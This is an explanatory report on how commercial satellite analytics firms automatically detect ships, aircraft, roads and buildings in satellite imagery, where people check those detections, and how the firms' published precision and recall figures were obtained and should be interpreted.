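# Human checking of automated detections at commercial satellite analytics firms

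## What do satellite analytics firms sell, and what can go wrong in a detection?

Commercial satellite analytics firms sell lists of what their software finds in images of the Earth's surface. A customer names an area, such as a naval port or a stretch of sea off Yemen, and the software searches each new image of it for ships, aircraft, vehicles or new buildings. The customer receives a file of *detections*, each of which is one object or change that the software reports at a stated place and time in an image. Navies and intelligence agencies buy these files to learn where their analysts should look, while commodity traders and insurers use them to follow cargo.

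The software is an image-recognition model trained to recognize ships from thousands of examples that people marked by hand. It sometimes reports a breaking wave as a boat or misses a real boat in haze. Whether anyone notices these mistakes depends on who looks at the output before someone acts on it, and the firms publish little about that.

### The firms

Planet's Dove satellites photograph nearly all the land on Earth every day, and the company says they have done so since 2017. This wide coverage limits detail, so Planet also runs SkySat, a much smaller fleet that takes sharp images of chosen places. It sells both the images and Analytic Feeds, which are subscriptions that each apply one detection model to one area for one period. The feeds in Planet's *Analytics Overview* detect vessels, aircraft, buildings and roads, as well as changes in buildings and roads.

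BlackSky focuses on sharp, frequent images of selected sites. It builds its own satellites (a second generation from 2021, a third from 2025) and sells access through a software platform called Spectra. Spectra marks and counts vessels, aircraft and vehicles inside an area the user draws, and compares images for changes. Some customers also buy satellites. *BlackSky books major export deal for rapid deployment of Gen-3 imaging satellite* (Clarence Oxford, 2026) reported an eight-figure contract for one satellite, its operation in orbit and a subscription to imagery and analytics. BlackSky's home page advertises "industry-leading precision" and "bias-free intelligence", with no number beside either phrase.

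Orbital Insight, founded in Palo Alto in 2013, had no satellites. It ran its software on other companies' images, which it combined with data such as mobile-phone locations. In a typical job, described by Debra Werner of SpaceNews, the firm used images from Airbus's Pléiades satellites to follow traffic on Beijing's 4th Ring Road through the pandemic. It counted 500 cars on 1 March 2020 and 1,131 on 20 April. Later the firm moved towards military objects. *Orbital Insight Unveils Multiclass Object Detection Algorithms for Ships, Aircraft and Vehicles*, a press release carried by SpaceRef, announced software to tell fighters from bombers and warships from fishing vessels. On 6 May 2024 Privateer, a Hawaiian company that until then had tracked objects in orbit, announced that it had bought Orbital Insight. SpaceNews reported that governments had supplied 70 percent of Orbital Insight's revenue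 over the previous twelve months.

Privateer has kept little of Orbital Insight's brand. In November 2024 Privateer (2024) launched TerraScope Maritime, a ship-tracking product that it described as growing out of Orbital Insight's TerraScope platform, and in 2026 it still advertises the product under that name. But its main offering is now a platform called Elements, and Orbital Insight's name no longer appears on Privateer's home page. The land module in Privateer's *Elements for Government* includes "Automated Target Recognition" and base monitoring. It is a fair guess that this module uses Orbital Insight's aircraft and vehicle detectors, but Privateer's product descriptions do not confirm it.

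The other main suppliers are Vantor, Capella Space, Ursa Space and SynMax. Vantor was formerly Maxar Intelligence, as Breaking Defense reported in *What's in a name* (2025). Capella and Ursa both search radar images. The company that holds a contract may not be the one that made the detector. When the US Navy renewed a $7.5 million ship-monitoring contract with Planet, the detections came from SynMax, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *US Navy Vessel Detection and Tracking Contract Renewed with Planet*.

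### From the satellite to the delivered file

This section follows a Planet image because Planet has published a step-by-step account of its ship detector, while BlackSky and Privateer mostly advertise results.

One of Planet's Dove satellites, at an altitude of 525 kilometres, captures a scene of roughly 32 by 20 kilometres. Planet's computers correct sensor errors, remove the distortion that terrain causes and match the scene against reference images to give every pixel a place on the map. The matching can fail because of cloud, or over open water, which has no fixed features to match. The scene's position then comes from the satellite's telemetry and is only approximate, so a real ship can appear in the wrong place.

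Each pixel covers a square of ground, and the length of that square's side is the *ground sample distance*, loosely called the resolution. For the Doves it is about 3 to 4 metres. Planet gives 3, and ESA, the European Space Agency, gives 3.0 to 4.1 for the older satellites and 3.7 upwards for the current ones. At 3 to 4 metres, a ship 25 metres long and 7 metres wide is about six to eight pixels long and two wide, and covers roughly 11 to 19 pixels in total. In a 50-centimetre image, it would cover 700.

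Ships in Planet's imagery show little more than an outline and a colour, and a 10-metre boat is only three pixels long. Planet's *What is the smallest size vessel that can be detected?* says that small islands, waves and clouds can be mistaken for small boats "even by the human eye". The company expects results to vary for vessels between 10 and 30 metres long and to be stronger above 50 metres. For aircraft, Planet's *Technical Specification* sets a minimum length or wingspan of 20 metres. An F-16 is about 15 metres long, so a customer counting fighters could miss some even when the product works as specified.

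Planet's *Technical Specification* for vessel detection describes a model that gives each pixel in an image a probability of belonging to a vessel. A second step draws a tilted box around each cluster of likely pixels and uses the box to compute the vessel's position, length, width and heading. The box also gets a *confidence score* from 0 to 1. For customers who pay for the enhanced version, the software also assigns a class such as Tanker, Cargo or Military and flags ships that seem to be transferring goods to one another.

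The software or its user then discards any detection that scores below a *threshold*. Planet delivers only detections that score at least 0.3, according to its help page *How do I interpret the score surfaced in object-detection-based Analytic Feeds?*, so customers never see the weaker candidates, including real ships. Capella Space keeps aircraft detections that score 0.5 or more in its main file and discards any outside a known airport. That rule is sensible, but it also excludes real aircraft parked elsewhere, such as on a motorway. Customers can set a higher threshold, though Planet's *Analytic Feeds Viewer* guide warns that a stricter filter may remove some true detections along with the false alarms.

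What arrives is a GeoJSON file, a standard text format for map data, with a link from each record to the source image. Planet's documentation for vessels includes example values for one record:

| Field | Example value |
|---|---|
| Time observed | 6 September 2026, 07:50 UTC |
| Length and width | 26.83 m and 7.61 m |
| Confidence that it is a vessel | 0.718 |
| Class, and confidence in the class | Tanker, 0.996 |
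| Confidence in a ship-to-ship transfer | 0.018 |
| Cloud cover in the image | 21% |
| Ground sample distance | 3.0 m |

This object is nine pixels long and two and a half wide, so the centimetres in its length mean very little. Its confidence score is 0.996 for the label "Tanker" but only 0.718 for being a vessel at all. These scores are consistent only if the class score is the confidence that the object is a tanker, assuming it is a vessel. A customer who sorted the file by class score alone would put this record near the top.

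A score of 0.718 means a 71.8 percent chance that the detection is a real vessel only if about 718 of every thousand detections with that score are real vessels. Establishing that requires comparing the detections with known ships.

### Object, class, activity

Each claim in such a record can be wrong on its own. The most basic claim is that an object exists. A *false positive* is a detection where no such object exists, and a *missed object*, or false negative, is a real object that the software did not report. In an FAQ about its feeds, Planet (2019) attributed false positives to waves, sea texture, islands, clouds and image artefacts, and missed objects to causes such as haze or a slightly different hull colour.

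Double counting is a less obvious fault. Two satellites may pass over the same port in one morning and produce two correct detections of one ship. In 2019, Planet said its counting service removed repeats that lay within 10 metres and 20 minutes of each other. This works for a moored ship but can miss repeats of a moving one, since a ship at 10 knots covers 10 metres in about two seconds.

The next kind of error is misclassification, where the box is in the right place but the label is wrong, such as a cargo ship labelled as a tanker or a trainer aircraft as a fighter. Finer distinctions require more pixels per object. Orbital Insight used Pléiades images and 50-centimetre SkySat images to try to distinguish fighters from bombers, while Planet names only broad classes for its 3-metre ship images.

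Claims about activity go furthest beyond what the image shows. At 3 metres per pixel, a satellite image can show two hulls side by side, but not oil passing through a hose between them. The software infers the transfer, so it can record one when ships are merely close together. Planet called this field "bunkered", which in shipping means that a vessel took on fuel, until 2 October 2026, when it changed the name to "sts_event", for a ship-to-ship transfer of any kind.

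Some inferences need a second source of data. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and a vessel that appears in an image without a matching broadcast may have switched its transmitter off. Privateer's *Maritime domain awareness* offering includes alerts for this "dark activity", along with loitering and transfers at sea. A wave misidentified as a ship also has no matching broadcast, so the false positive is reported as a suspicious ship. A ship that is broadcasting can be flagged too if the image is badly positioned, because its location in the image won't match the one it broadcasts.

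Change detection has its own errors. To find new roads, Planet's 2019 method compared road detections across a series of monthly mosaics, which are images stitched together from many scenes. Shadows and small shifts between months made roads appear and disappear in the detections, so Planet smoothed the series over time. The smoothing delayed reports, and a real, correctly located new road could be reported late. Because the product covered only new construction, Planet would not have counted a demolished building as a missed object, though a customer looking for bomb damage might have.

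### How to count the errors

Suppose an image shows 10 ships. The software reports 9 detections, of which 8 are ships and 1 is a wave, so it has missed 2 ships.

*Precision* is the share of detections that are correct, here 8 of 9, or 0.89. *Recall* is the share of real objects that the software detected, here 8 of 10, or 0.80. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.84. Planet publishes figures in this range for ships over 25 metres. F1 gives false detections and missed objects equal weight, but few customers consider them equally serious. A coastguard with one patrol boat may worry more about sending it to a wave mistaken for a ship, while an admiral may worry more about the two ships the software missed.

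Precision and recall both depend on the threshold, which is the minimum score a detection needs to be kept. Suppose a detector finds eight of ten ships and mistakes one wave for a ship. Six of the detected ships score higher than the wave, and two small ones score lower. If the customer raises the threshold enough to remove the wave, the two small ships are removed too. Precision rises from 8 of 9 to 6 of 6, and recall falls from 8 of 10 to 6 of 10. Published precision and recall figures therefore mean little without the threshold used to produce them.

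Precision depends on the software and on *prevalence*, which is how common the sought object is in the area. If the same detector searches an equally rough stretch of water with only one ship in it, finds that ship and again reports one wave, its precision is 1 of 2. The same effect appears when a customer narrows the list to "dark" vessels, those not broadcasting on AIS. If 7 of the 8 ships in the first example broadcast on AIS, the narrowed list contains one real ship and one wave, so half of it is wrong although the detector's precision was 0.89.

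Whether a detection counts as correct usually depends on its *intersection over union* (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area they cover. One box comes from the software and the other from a person, and benchmarks commonly require an IoU of at least 0.5. This is a strict test for small objects. A ship 30 metres long and 9 wide, for example, covers only 10 by 3 pixels in a 3-metre image. If the software's box is the right size but one pixel too far along the hull, the IoU is 0.82. If it is one pixel off to the side instead, the IoU is 0.50, and if it is one pixel off in both directions, the IoU is 0.43. In that last case, the detection counts as a false positive and the ship as a missed object, even though any customer would say the software had found it.

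Researchers who compare detectors usually want a score that does not depend on a single confidence threshold, such as *mean average precision* (mAP). They rank the detections by confidence, record the precision at each correctly detected ship, count zero for each missed ship, and average these values. In the example, where the wave ranks seventh, the score is 0.78. If the wave ranked first, the score would be 0.62, although the precision, recall and F1 of all nine detections together would not change. Benchmarks smooth the precision-recall curve differently, which shifts the values slightly. The "mean" refers to averaging the scores across object classes, usually with equal weight for rare and common classes.

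All of these numbers compare the software's detections with *reference labels*, the annotations that people made on the images, rather than with what was actually at sea. The field often calls these labels ground truth, but they can be wrong. In *Aircraft Detection at Planetary Scale*, Van Etten, Shermeyer and colleagues describe an airfield where Planet's model seemed to miss the same aircraft repeatedly. When they checked a sharp SkySat image, they found that the aircraft was painted on the tarmac. If a labeller with only the coarse image had marked it as a plane, the model's recall would have fallen even though the model was right.

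## Where in the process do people check the software's work?

People can check a detector's work at five points. They label the images the model learns from, and they score the finished model on test images. Someone at the firm can review the detections before delivery, and the customer can review them again afterwards. Finally, someone can send the mistakes back so the next model makes fewer of them.

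According to satellite analytics firms' own documents, human checking mostly happens in labelling and scoring before a model is released, and by customers after delivery. This differs from a common description of these firms, in which their analysts confirm the software's detections before delivery. The clearest exception is Ursa Space, which offers a human check before delivery as an option.

### Labelling the training images

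Planet's ship detector was trained on thousands of the company's own images, taken over different oceans and in different seasons, in which people had marked the ships by hand. Planet does not publish who these people were, how many looked at each image, or what happened when they disagreed. These details matter most for small boats, which people, like software, can mistake for waves.

Because its Dove images are coarse, Planet has its labellers mark aircraft in sharper SkySat images, then transfers the labels to Dove images of the same airfields. The training set holds more than 15,000 of these labels from hundreds of airfields. Planet uses only pairs of images taken within three minutes of each other, which limits how far aircraft can move between them. An aircraft taxiing at 20 knots would still cover nearly two kilometres in that time, leaving its label in the wrong place. This probably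 spoils few labels, because Planet's detector looks for aircraft at rest.

The main evidence of how BlackSky labels images is its job advertisements. BlackSky's *Senior Image Annotation/Quality Control Analyst*, an advertisement copied on a recruitment site, describes someone who oversees "remote data labeling teams", defines the types of object, writes the instructions and finds images to label. Applicants should have managed workers from labelling contractors such as CloudFactory, Hive or iMerit. BlackSky's *Staff Image Annotation/Quality Control Analyst*, a more senior version of the job, calls the teams "external". So outside contractors probably label much of BlackSky's training data and its own staff check their work, though the advertisements don't show how well anyone does this. BlackSky also prefers applicants who know the Segment Anything Model, software that outlines objects in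 pictures, so some labels may start as a machine's outline that a person accepts or corrects.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, builds the ship detectors for Skylight, a free service that helps coastguards and other agencies find illegal fishing. In *Protecting marine life with AI* (2023), Ai2 argues that only people with deep experience of satellite images can label them correctly, especially radar and infrared ones, and that Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, "is not an option". This doesn't count against BlackSky's approach, because its newest satellites take photographs at 35 centimetres per pixel, in which a lorry is easy to recognise, whereas a ship in a radar image is a bright smear that takes training to read.

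Preligens, a French supplier to armed forces that now belongs to the aerospace group Safran, says it has a database of nearly 18 million objects labelled by its own annotators and experts with a military background. Maxar, now Vantor, has at least planned to have its labels checked. An annotator job it advertised on the job board Space Talent includes validating existing annotations and finding errors in labelled datasets. None of these documents gives a labelling error rate, and the quality control behind open datasets such as xView is much easier to inspect.

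### Scoring the model on test images

Before releasing a model, a firm tests it on labelled images held out from training. Planet sets aside 20 percent of the hand-labelled data for its ship detector, and the detector's published precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.84 come from this test. Software can compare the detections with the labels, but people make the labels, and the same labelling effort covered both the training and test images. If the labellers habitually marked a certain kind of breaking wave as a boat, the model would learn to do the same, and the test would count those detections as correct.

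Poor reference labels can also make a model look worse than it is. Maxar's *How we use machine learning for targeted location monitoring*, written when Maxar's imagery business was called DigitalGlobe, describes a trial at the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. Staff counted every vessel in the port by eye and compared their count with the model's. The model's count fell short because it had been trained only on ships longer than 5 metres, while the staff had also counted smaller boats. The team concluded that it needed to re-examine its own counts.

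Preligens tests each new detector before installing it, using both measurements and what it calls qualitative tests. It doesn't state the score a detector must reach. The company says it issues a new release every six weeks and that customers receive the metrics they need to monitor the detector once it is running on their own systems.

A detector that scores well before release may do worse in live use. Skylight's team trained and validated a ship detector for images from Landsat, the American survey satellites, using about 18,000 labelled vessels. It reached an F1 score of 78.8 percent on the validation images. In a talk about the project, Skylight listed the "massive gap" between such offline results and live performance as a lesson. Part of the gap may arise because people who assemble a test set look for images with ships, while a live service searches mostly empty sea.

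The analyst in BlackSky's advertisement is to assess models "in development and production" and measure them against service-level agreements, the contract terms that set a minimum performance. Measuring precision and recall in production normally requires someone to label at least a sample of the live images. BlackSky therefore probably has people looking at real detections, but it doesn't publish the size of the sample or the results. The firm can learn from such a sample how often its model is wrong, but the check doesn't correct files that customers have already received.

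### Reviewing detections before delivery

Ursa Space's *Vessel Watch* describes a product that finds ships in radar images and two arrangements for reviewing its results. If a customer needs high accuracy, Ursa may suggest that its experts review the results before sending them. If a customer needs speed, Ursa sends the software's output at once and a reviewed version later. The automated file is ready 10 to 15 minutes after Ursa receives the image. The reviewed version takes roughly another "24-48 business hours", which could mean three to six eight-hour working days or just a day or two.

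Even if the reviewed file takes only one day, a ship making 10 knots travels 240 nautical miles in that time, and Ursa's image is already 4 to 12 hours old when it arrives. A trader counting tankers over a month can wait for the reviewed file, but a patrol boat's crew can't.

Ursa does not say whether its reviewers check only the software's detections or also search the image for ships it missed, which takes far longer. Ursa Space's *Object Detection Product Format* has separate fields for confidence in the detection, the AIS match and the object's class, but no field for a reviewer's decision. A colleague who receives single records from a customer therefore cannot tell from them whether they came from the reviewed version. The example file in the product description comes from a 2022 image, so Ursa's practice may have changed since.

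SynMax, which supplied the detections in Planet's contract with the US Navy, is less clear about where people check its software's work. According to its *How Satellite Vessel Detection Works*, the firm compares each possible ship with AIS, tries to name those that "warrant it" and then applies "judgment". The document does not say whether a person or a program does the judging. In a press release, SynMax describes Theia, its ship-tracking product, as "supported by expert human analysis". That could mean that people check every detection, or that a few analysts write reports about interesting ships.

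SynMax's *Theia Year in Review* (2026) advertises more than 33 million vessel detections since 2024. At ten seconds each, checking them all would take about 92,000 hours, or some 20 people working full time for more than two years. A firm could do that, but it would probably say so in its advertising. SynMax also counts 164,000 "dark" ships, and three or four people could have spent five minutes on each of those. SynMax's analysts probably examine selected dark ships and let most other detections through unchecked. If so, they may catch a wave that the software reported as a dark ship, but they won't find a ship that it missed. The Journal of Space Commerce mentions no analysts in its account of the Navy contract.

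Vantor markets automation as the main feature of its detection products. Its *Maxar Awarded Contract by NGA to Deliver AI-Powered Object Detection Services* (2025) announced that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US military and intelligence services, had ordered "automated AI/ML-generated object detections" of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars. For ships, Vantor's *Product Overview* describes an "automated vessel detection pipeline", and its *Data Delivery* lists detection files, image cutouts and alerts, with no separate reviewed file. Royce Geo, a smaller American supplier, also promoted automation when it demonstrated its detection software to the US Army, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Automated remote sensing tech demonstrated for U.S. Army by Royce Geo* (2023).

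Vantor's predecessor once described people checking detections one at a time. In the DigitalGlobe trials, Maxar's staff marked each result thumbs-up or thumbs-down and used the marks to filter the list before counting. The trials were a demonstration at a few sites, not a service to customers, and the staff had hand-picked the images for their clear skies.

Preligens, by contrast, sells the detector itself. Its brochure describes software that runs "on premise or in the cloud", and military customers can use it on images from their own satellites. When the software runs on a customer's computers, Preligens has no delivery to review, so the customer's analysts do any checking.

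SpaceNews' *As satellite imagery evolves, its role in operations comes into view* (2026) quotes Robert Cardillo, who chairs the board of the US Geospatial Intelligence Foundation, praising the "human-in-the-loop approach" of HyperReveal, Safran's current detection system. In the same example, HyperReveal classified nearly 4,000 vessels in under eight minutes, or about eight a second, which is too fast for anyone to check them. Cardillo used the phrase because imagery analysts had trained the system. A buyer could easily take "human in the loop" to mean that someone confirms the detections, but here it refers to work that people finished before the software processed the image.

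BlackSky uses nearly the opposite phrase, which is just as easy to misread. Its chief operating officer, Nick Merski, told Via Satellite in 2025 that there is "no human in the loop" between a customer's order and the delivery of data, giving as examples planning which images to take, watching the satellites' telemetry and assuring image quality. Years earlier, Hanna and McGonigle's *The new and increasing contribution of High Resolution SmallSat Optical Constellations* had advertised "No Man in the Loop" for the quality checks and delivery of BlackSky's images. Neither statement is about confirming detections. A sharp, cloud-free image can pass a quality check and still contain a truck that the software mistakes for a missile launcher.

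Merski gives a reason to doubt that BlackSky's staff confirm every detection. He says one 20-kilometre scene contains 50,000 to 70,000 objects. A person who spent five seconds on each would need 70 to 97 hours for a single image. BlackSky's analysts may well review selected detections, perhaps at a few sites that a customer cares about, but the company has published no such procedure. Scot Currie, then its chief solutions architect, told Erwin (2021) that analysts still had to do a lot of work to win customers' trust in the information. He did not say whether he meant BlackSky's analysts or the customers'.

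Planet's specifications for ship and aircraft detections describe no human review before delivery. Each ship detection is marked "Provisional" or "Refined", but this label refers to the ship's position on the map, not to a check by a reviewer. Planet may recalculate the position when it has better data about where the satellite was pointing.

Some suppliers use a second model to do checks that an analyst might otherwise do. By default, Ursa Space passes its detections through a "false alarm filter", a model trained to recognize likely mistakes, and accepts losing a small number of real ships as a result. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that maps activity at sea, also uses more than one model to check pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. One model finds candidates, and others then examine a thumbnail of each. In a 2025 description, Global Fishing Watch said that it trains these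 later models to recognize and remove rocks, reefs, wave crests, clouds and sea ice. It warns users in *Sentinel-2 Vessel Detections* that the filters will probably remove some real vessels and let some noise through.

A second model that processes the same pixels also has little new information. If a cloud looks exactly like a boat at that resolution, both models may make the same mistake. Vantor's Sentry system can use a different sensor, following a radar detection with a high-resolution photograph to move from detection to confirmation "without manual intervention", as ExecutiveBiz reported in 2026. That April, Vantor agreed to connect Sentry to Windward's maritime platform, and Windward (2026) promoted the combination as an automated system. A photograph is much better evidence than a second analysis of the radar image, if the ship is still there when the satellite takes the photograph.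 If no ship appears, the radar detection may have been false or the ship may have sailed away.

SkyTruth, an environmental non-profit whose Cerulean software looks for oil slicks at sea, publishes a more specific account of how people review single detections than any of the commercial firms do. SkyTruth's *Verified Slicks* (2025) explains that users can request a review of a slick. An expert then examines the shape and pattern of the dark patch in the radar image and compares it with the wind and nearby ship traffic. The experts review slicks on request, after Cerulean has already shown them to users, so a false slick that nobody asks about stays on the map.

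### Checking by the customer

There is little documented review before delivery, so the customer's own checks are important. What customers can check depends largely on which images come with the detections.

| Product | Images included | Mistakes a customer can find in them |
|---|---|---|
| Planet ships, standard | None | None |
| Planet ships, with open water monitoring | Open-water images of the area | False positives and missed ships |
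| Planet aircraft | Full images of the area | False positives and missed aircraft |
| Ursa ships | A small cutout around each detection | False positives |
| Vantor ships | A cutout around each detection, with full image strips as a separate delivery | False positives, and missed ships if the customer has the strips |

Planet recommends its standard ship product to customers who already have images or other maritime data. Customers without either get a list of positions and scores, but no image to check whether a detected ship is really a wave.

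Cutouts are quick to check, but they can't show a ship the software missed, because the software makes a cutout only where it reports something. Lehmann's *How it works*, a guide to the Starboard maritime platform, describes a high-resolution image containing a 60-metre vessel that the software had not reported. An analyst found the vessel because it was broadcasting on AIS. Starboard includes full images in its map, so it has a commercial reason to stress this weakness, but the weakness is real. In Vantor's browser application, for instance, a user sees the detections, while the full strips exist only as files in a separate store.

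Customers can find missed ships more quickly with AIS than by searching a whole image by eye. They list the ships that were broadcasting inside the image and look for those with no detection. Ursa Space may make this list for its own analysis, but it leaves the list out of the standard product. The list also omits any ship that had switched off its transmitter, and these are the ships many customers most want to find.

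According to Capella Space's *Vessel Detection Files*, customers also receive a diagnostic file produced without a confidence threshold or the mask that removes detections on land. A customer who suspects that the software discarded a ship in a harbour can look for it in that file. Planet's customers cannot do this for candidates that scored below 0.3.

Planet gives customers for its aircraft detections the full images and suggests using them for "visual verification". These are coarse Dove images, but Planet had its labellers use SkySat images because they show aircraft more clearly, so a customer checking a detection sees less detail than the labellers did. A new SkySat image would be sharper, but the aircraft may have left by the time the image arrives.

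Planet's browser tool, the Analytic Feeds Viewer, has a review procedure for detected changes in roads and buildings. The user steps through the detections and clicks "No Change" to remove false positives. One button exports only the reviewed detections, and the button next to it exports all of them. For its maps of existing roads and buildings, Planet offers a slider that fades the software's result to show the image beneath.

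Customers can also tally the mistakes they find to learn how far to trust a feed. Planet made this harder on 2 October 2026, when it removed the model's name and version from its ship records. Suppose a customer has checked a thousand detections and found that 110 were wrong. If Planet then replaces the model, the 11 percent error rate no longer applies, and the records do not openly show the change. Planet computes each detection's identifying code partly from the model version, but a customer can't work out the version from the code. The aircraft records still give the model version. Planet also removed the height of the sun from the ship records, which would have helped a customer see whether errors cluster in images with glare. It did add a rating of how accurately it has positioned the image, which helps in matching ships to AIS.

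The most convincing check is to send someone to look at what the software detected. In Operation Nightwatch, a 12-day search for illegal fishing around the Marshall Islands, Starboard found a possible dark ship in a radar image that Vantor's system had ordered, and a patrol aircraft went to search for it. Vantor's *Marshall Islands Operation Nightwatch strengthens maritime sovereignty* reports that the crew confirmed a target vessel by sight. SpaceNews reported that the operation detected 43 vessels and confirmed six high-priority targets. Few customers can send an aircraft to every detection, and those who can will send it where the software has already reported something.

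### Feeding corrections back

A correction helps only one customer unless it reaches the people who train the model. Skylight has the most explicit arrangement for passing corrections on to them. Users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down next to each detection, and Ai2 says it can use these grades as a training signal. Ai2 retrains and upgrades its models every month. When it described the system in 2023, more than 300 organizations used Skylight, which produced tens of thousands of detections a day.

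Ai2 reported F1 scores above 80 percent for Sentinel-1 (radar) and Sentinel-2 (optical images), and above 90 percent for VIIRS, which detects ships' lights at night. These scores come from offline tests, not users' grades, so they don't show how much the grading helps. Ai2 doesn't say how many grades it receives or what difference they make to a new model.

The grades also vary in quality. A coastguard officer who reaches the position and finds no ship knows that the detection was false, unless the ship had moved on. Someone who glances at the image and clicks thumbs-down is judging from a few pixels. Users can also grade only what the software has shown them, so their grades can help train a model to stop reporting wind turbines, but a ship that it missed gives them no detection to grade. This suits Skylight's priorities to some extent, because Ai2 considers false positives especially costly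 for users who would burn fuel chasing them. Ai2 also reduces false positives by screening out turbines, oil platforms and other fixed structures, using a map that it updates regularly.

Ai2 may no longer retrain every month. Skylight's *Release Notes* (2026) list one new ship-detection model from August to October, for Landsat in September, but Ai2 may not announce smaller updates.

The commercial firms say much less about this step. Planet says it continually expands its training data to "address issues as they arise", but not whether those issues include mistakes that customers report. It presents the "No Change" button in its viewer as a way to clean up the customer's own export. BlackSky's quality control analyst is well placed to turn production errors into new training examples. The job advertisement covers work on both production errors and training examples, but does not describe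 how one would become the other.

Preligens can have trouble getting analysts' corrections because its detectors run on customers' own installations. A military customer may be unwilling to let either the image or the correction leave its site, so an analyst could reject the same false aircraft detection every morning without Preligens finding out.

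## What accuracy do the firms claim, and how were the figures obtained?

Planet publishes precision and recall figures, which it measured itself, for the ships, aircraft, roads and buildings that its software detects. BlackSky advertises high precision without giving a number. Orbital Insight's listing for *Multi-Class Aircraft Detections* on Amazon's data marketplace gives no accuracy figure either, but the company has compared its estimates of stored oil with US government data, according to Via Satellite (2016).

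| Product | Claim | What the claim covers | Test data | Date | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet, ships | Precision 0.89, recall 0.84, F1 0.86 | Ships over 25 m, in open water | 20% of Planet's hand-labelled set | Test undated, page revised October 2026 | Planet |
| Planet, aircraft | Precision 0.87, recall 0.78, F1 0.82 | Parked aircraft of 20 m or more | "Globally distributed" set, size not given | Undated | Planet |
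| Planet, roads | Precision 0.77, recall 0.68, F1 0.72 | Roads in single images | 20% of about 10,000 images, with labels from Microsoft's open data | Undated | Planet |
| Planet, buildings | 0.81 on all three | Buildings in single images | The same images | Undated | Planet |
| Planet, new roads and buildings | Precision 0.94, no recall | Changes the software reported | Hundreds of changes in over 100 regions, checked by hand | Undated | Planet |
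| BlackSky, ships, aircraft and vehicles | "Industry-leading precision" | Not specified | None given | 2026 | No measurement given |
| Orbital Insight, aircraft | No figure | Four classes at 342 airfields | None given | Images from 2017 | No measurement given |
| Orbital Insight, US oil stocks, in Via Satellite | "Closely matching" official reports | National total | Six years of US government data | 2016 | Orbital Insight |

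### Planet's ship figures

If 1,000 ships longer than 25 metres lie in open water, a recall of 0.84 means that Planet's software finds 840 of them and misses 160. At a precision of 0.89, the delivered file holds about 944 detections, of which about 104 are false. That is a decent result for images in which a 25-metre ship is eight pixels long, but it applies only under Planet's stated conditions, which exclude much of what its customers look for.

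The size limit excludes most fishing boats and practically all speedboats, although Planet's *Vessel Detection* markets the product to agencies that pursue illegal fishing and smuggling. Among ships above the limit, detection is more reliable for those longer than 50 metres, according to Planet's *Vessel Detection Size Guidelines*. The published recall is a single figure for everything from a 26-metre trawler to a 300-metre tanker. If a third of the ships in the test were shorter than 50 metres, and the software found 95 percent of the longer ones, the published recall would mean that it found only 62 percent of the shorter ones.

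Planet (2019) referred customers who asked about accuracy to a separate Performance Factsheet, which warned that global figures "can be misleading" and broke its results down by land cover and vessel size. Planet's current specification gives one set of figures for all seas and all ships above the size limit.

In 2019 Planet's detector was "optimized for ports and shorelines only", and the company said it would need different training data for the open sea, with its wakes and rough water. Planet's published accuracy figures now cover only open water, though it also advertises daily ship detection "across ports and coastlines". A customer who counts warships at a naval base therefore has no accuracy figure to go by. Ports are easier in some ways, because the water is calm and the ships are still. But the software draws one box around each cluster of likely ship pixels, so it could count two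 ships moored side by side as one.

Planet does not say how it chose the 20 percent of labelled images it kept for testing. If it chose them at random, many probably show the same straits and anchorages as the training images. The figures would then measure accuracy in waters the model was trained on, and a customer watching another coast could get worse results. Planet could have tested for this by holding out whole regions. It also describes the 20 percent as held out "for validation". Machine-learning teams often use a validation set to choose between versions of a model, then take the final score from a separate test set, because the version that does best on one set of images tends to do slightly worse on others. Planet mentions no separate test set for ships.

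It doesn't give the number of ships in the test either, but this probably matters less. A fifth of "thousands of images" is at least a few hundred. Even if those images contained only 500 ships that met the conditions, a recall of 0.84 would vary by chance by only about 0.03 either way. Recall could easily differ by more than that in a sea the images didn't cover.

The missing threshold is a bigger problem, because Planet delivers every detection that scores at least 0.3 but doesn't say whether it measured precision and recall at that threshold. If it measured them at 0.5, for example, customers receive more false detections than the published precision implies, but also more real ships than the published recall implies. Customers cannot repeat the test to find out which threshold Planet used, because they don't have the labels or the rule for deciding when a detection matches a label.

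Planet's test probably counted whole ships rather than pixels, though this isn't certain. Planet explains precision as the likelihood that an identified vessel is an actual vessel, and a limit of 25 metres makes little sense for pixels. But it also says the test measured the segmentation model, the part of the software that gives each pixel a probability. If Planet counted pixels, one tanker 300 metres long and 45 wide would count as much as about 60 ships the size of a small trawler, and the figures would barely reflect accuracy on small ships.

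Recall also covers only the share of *labelled* ships that the software found, a limit that better reporting would not remove. Planet's labellers apparently marked ships in the same coarse images that the software searches, so a boat that nobody could make out in the image has no label, and missing it does not lower the measured recall. Recall measured against all the boats actually present must be lower.

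According to Planet's own specification, its software misses about one large ship in six. This contradicts a literal reading of the company's product page, which says of ships, "If it is on the surface, we can see it." In context, the sentence means that satellites don't depend on a ship's radio broadcasts, which is true and useful.

### Ship types and transfers

Planet publishes no accuracy figures for the ship classes and transfer flags in its enhanced product. A cargo ship that the software labels "Military" presumably counts as a correct detection in the published precision figure, because it is still a vessel.

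Skylight, the free service for coastguards, does publish how often its software gets a ship's type wrong. Its *Vessel attribute estimations* compares the type that the software inferred from the image with the type that the ship reported over AIS. The two agreed for 78 percent of ships. The software recognized 70 percent of the actual fishing vessels, and it was right about 82 percent of the ships it called fishing vessels. Planet's classifier may do better or worse, because its images and classes are different.

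Skylight also reports that its software correctly separates moving from stationary vessels 94 percent of the time. The figure is high because almost all of the 50,883 vessels in the underlying table were moving, and the software classified almost every vessel as moving. It recognized only 9 of the 3,217 stationary vessels. Skylight deserves credit for publishing the table, since the percentage alone would have hidden this failure.

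An accuracy figure could also be misleading for ship-to-ship transfers. Most ships at any moment aren't transferring anything, so software that never flagged a transfer would be right about nearly every ship. If Planet ever publishes an accuracy figure for this feature, customers will need to know how many real transfers were in the test and how many of them the software found.

### Aircraft, and the difference between a count and a list

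Planet's figures imply that at an airfield with 50 large parked aircraft, the software would find 39, miss 11 and report about 6 that aren't there. The customer would see a total of 45, which is only 10 percent too low despite the software's 17 mistakes.

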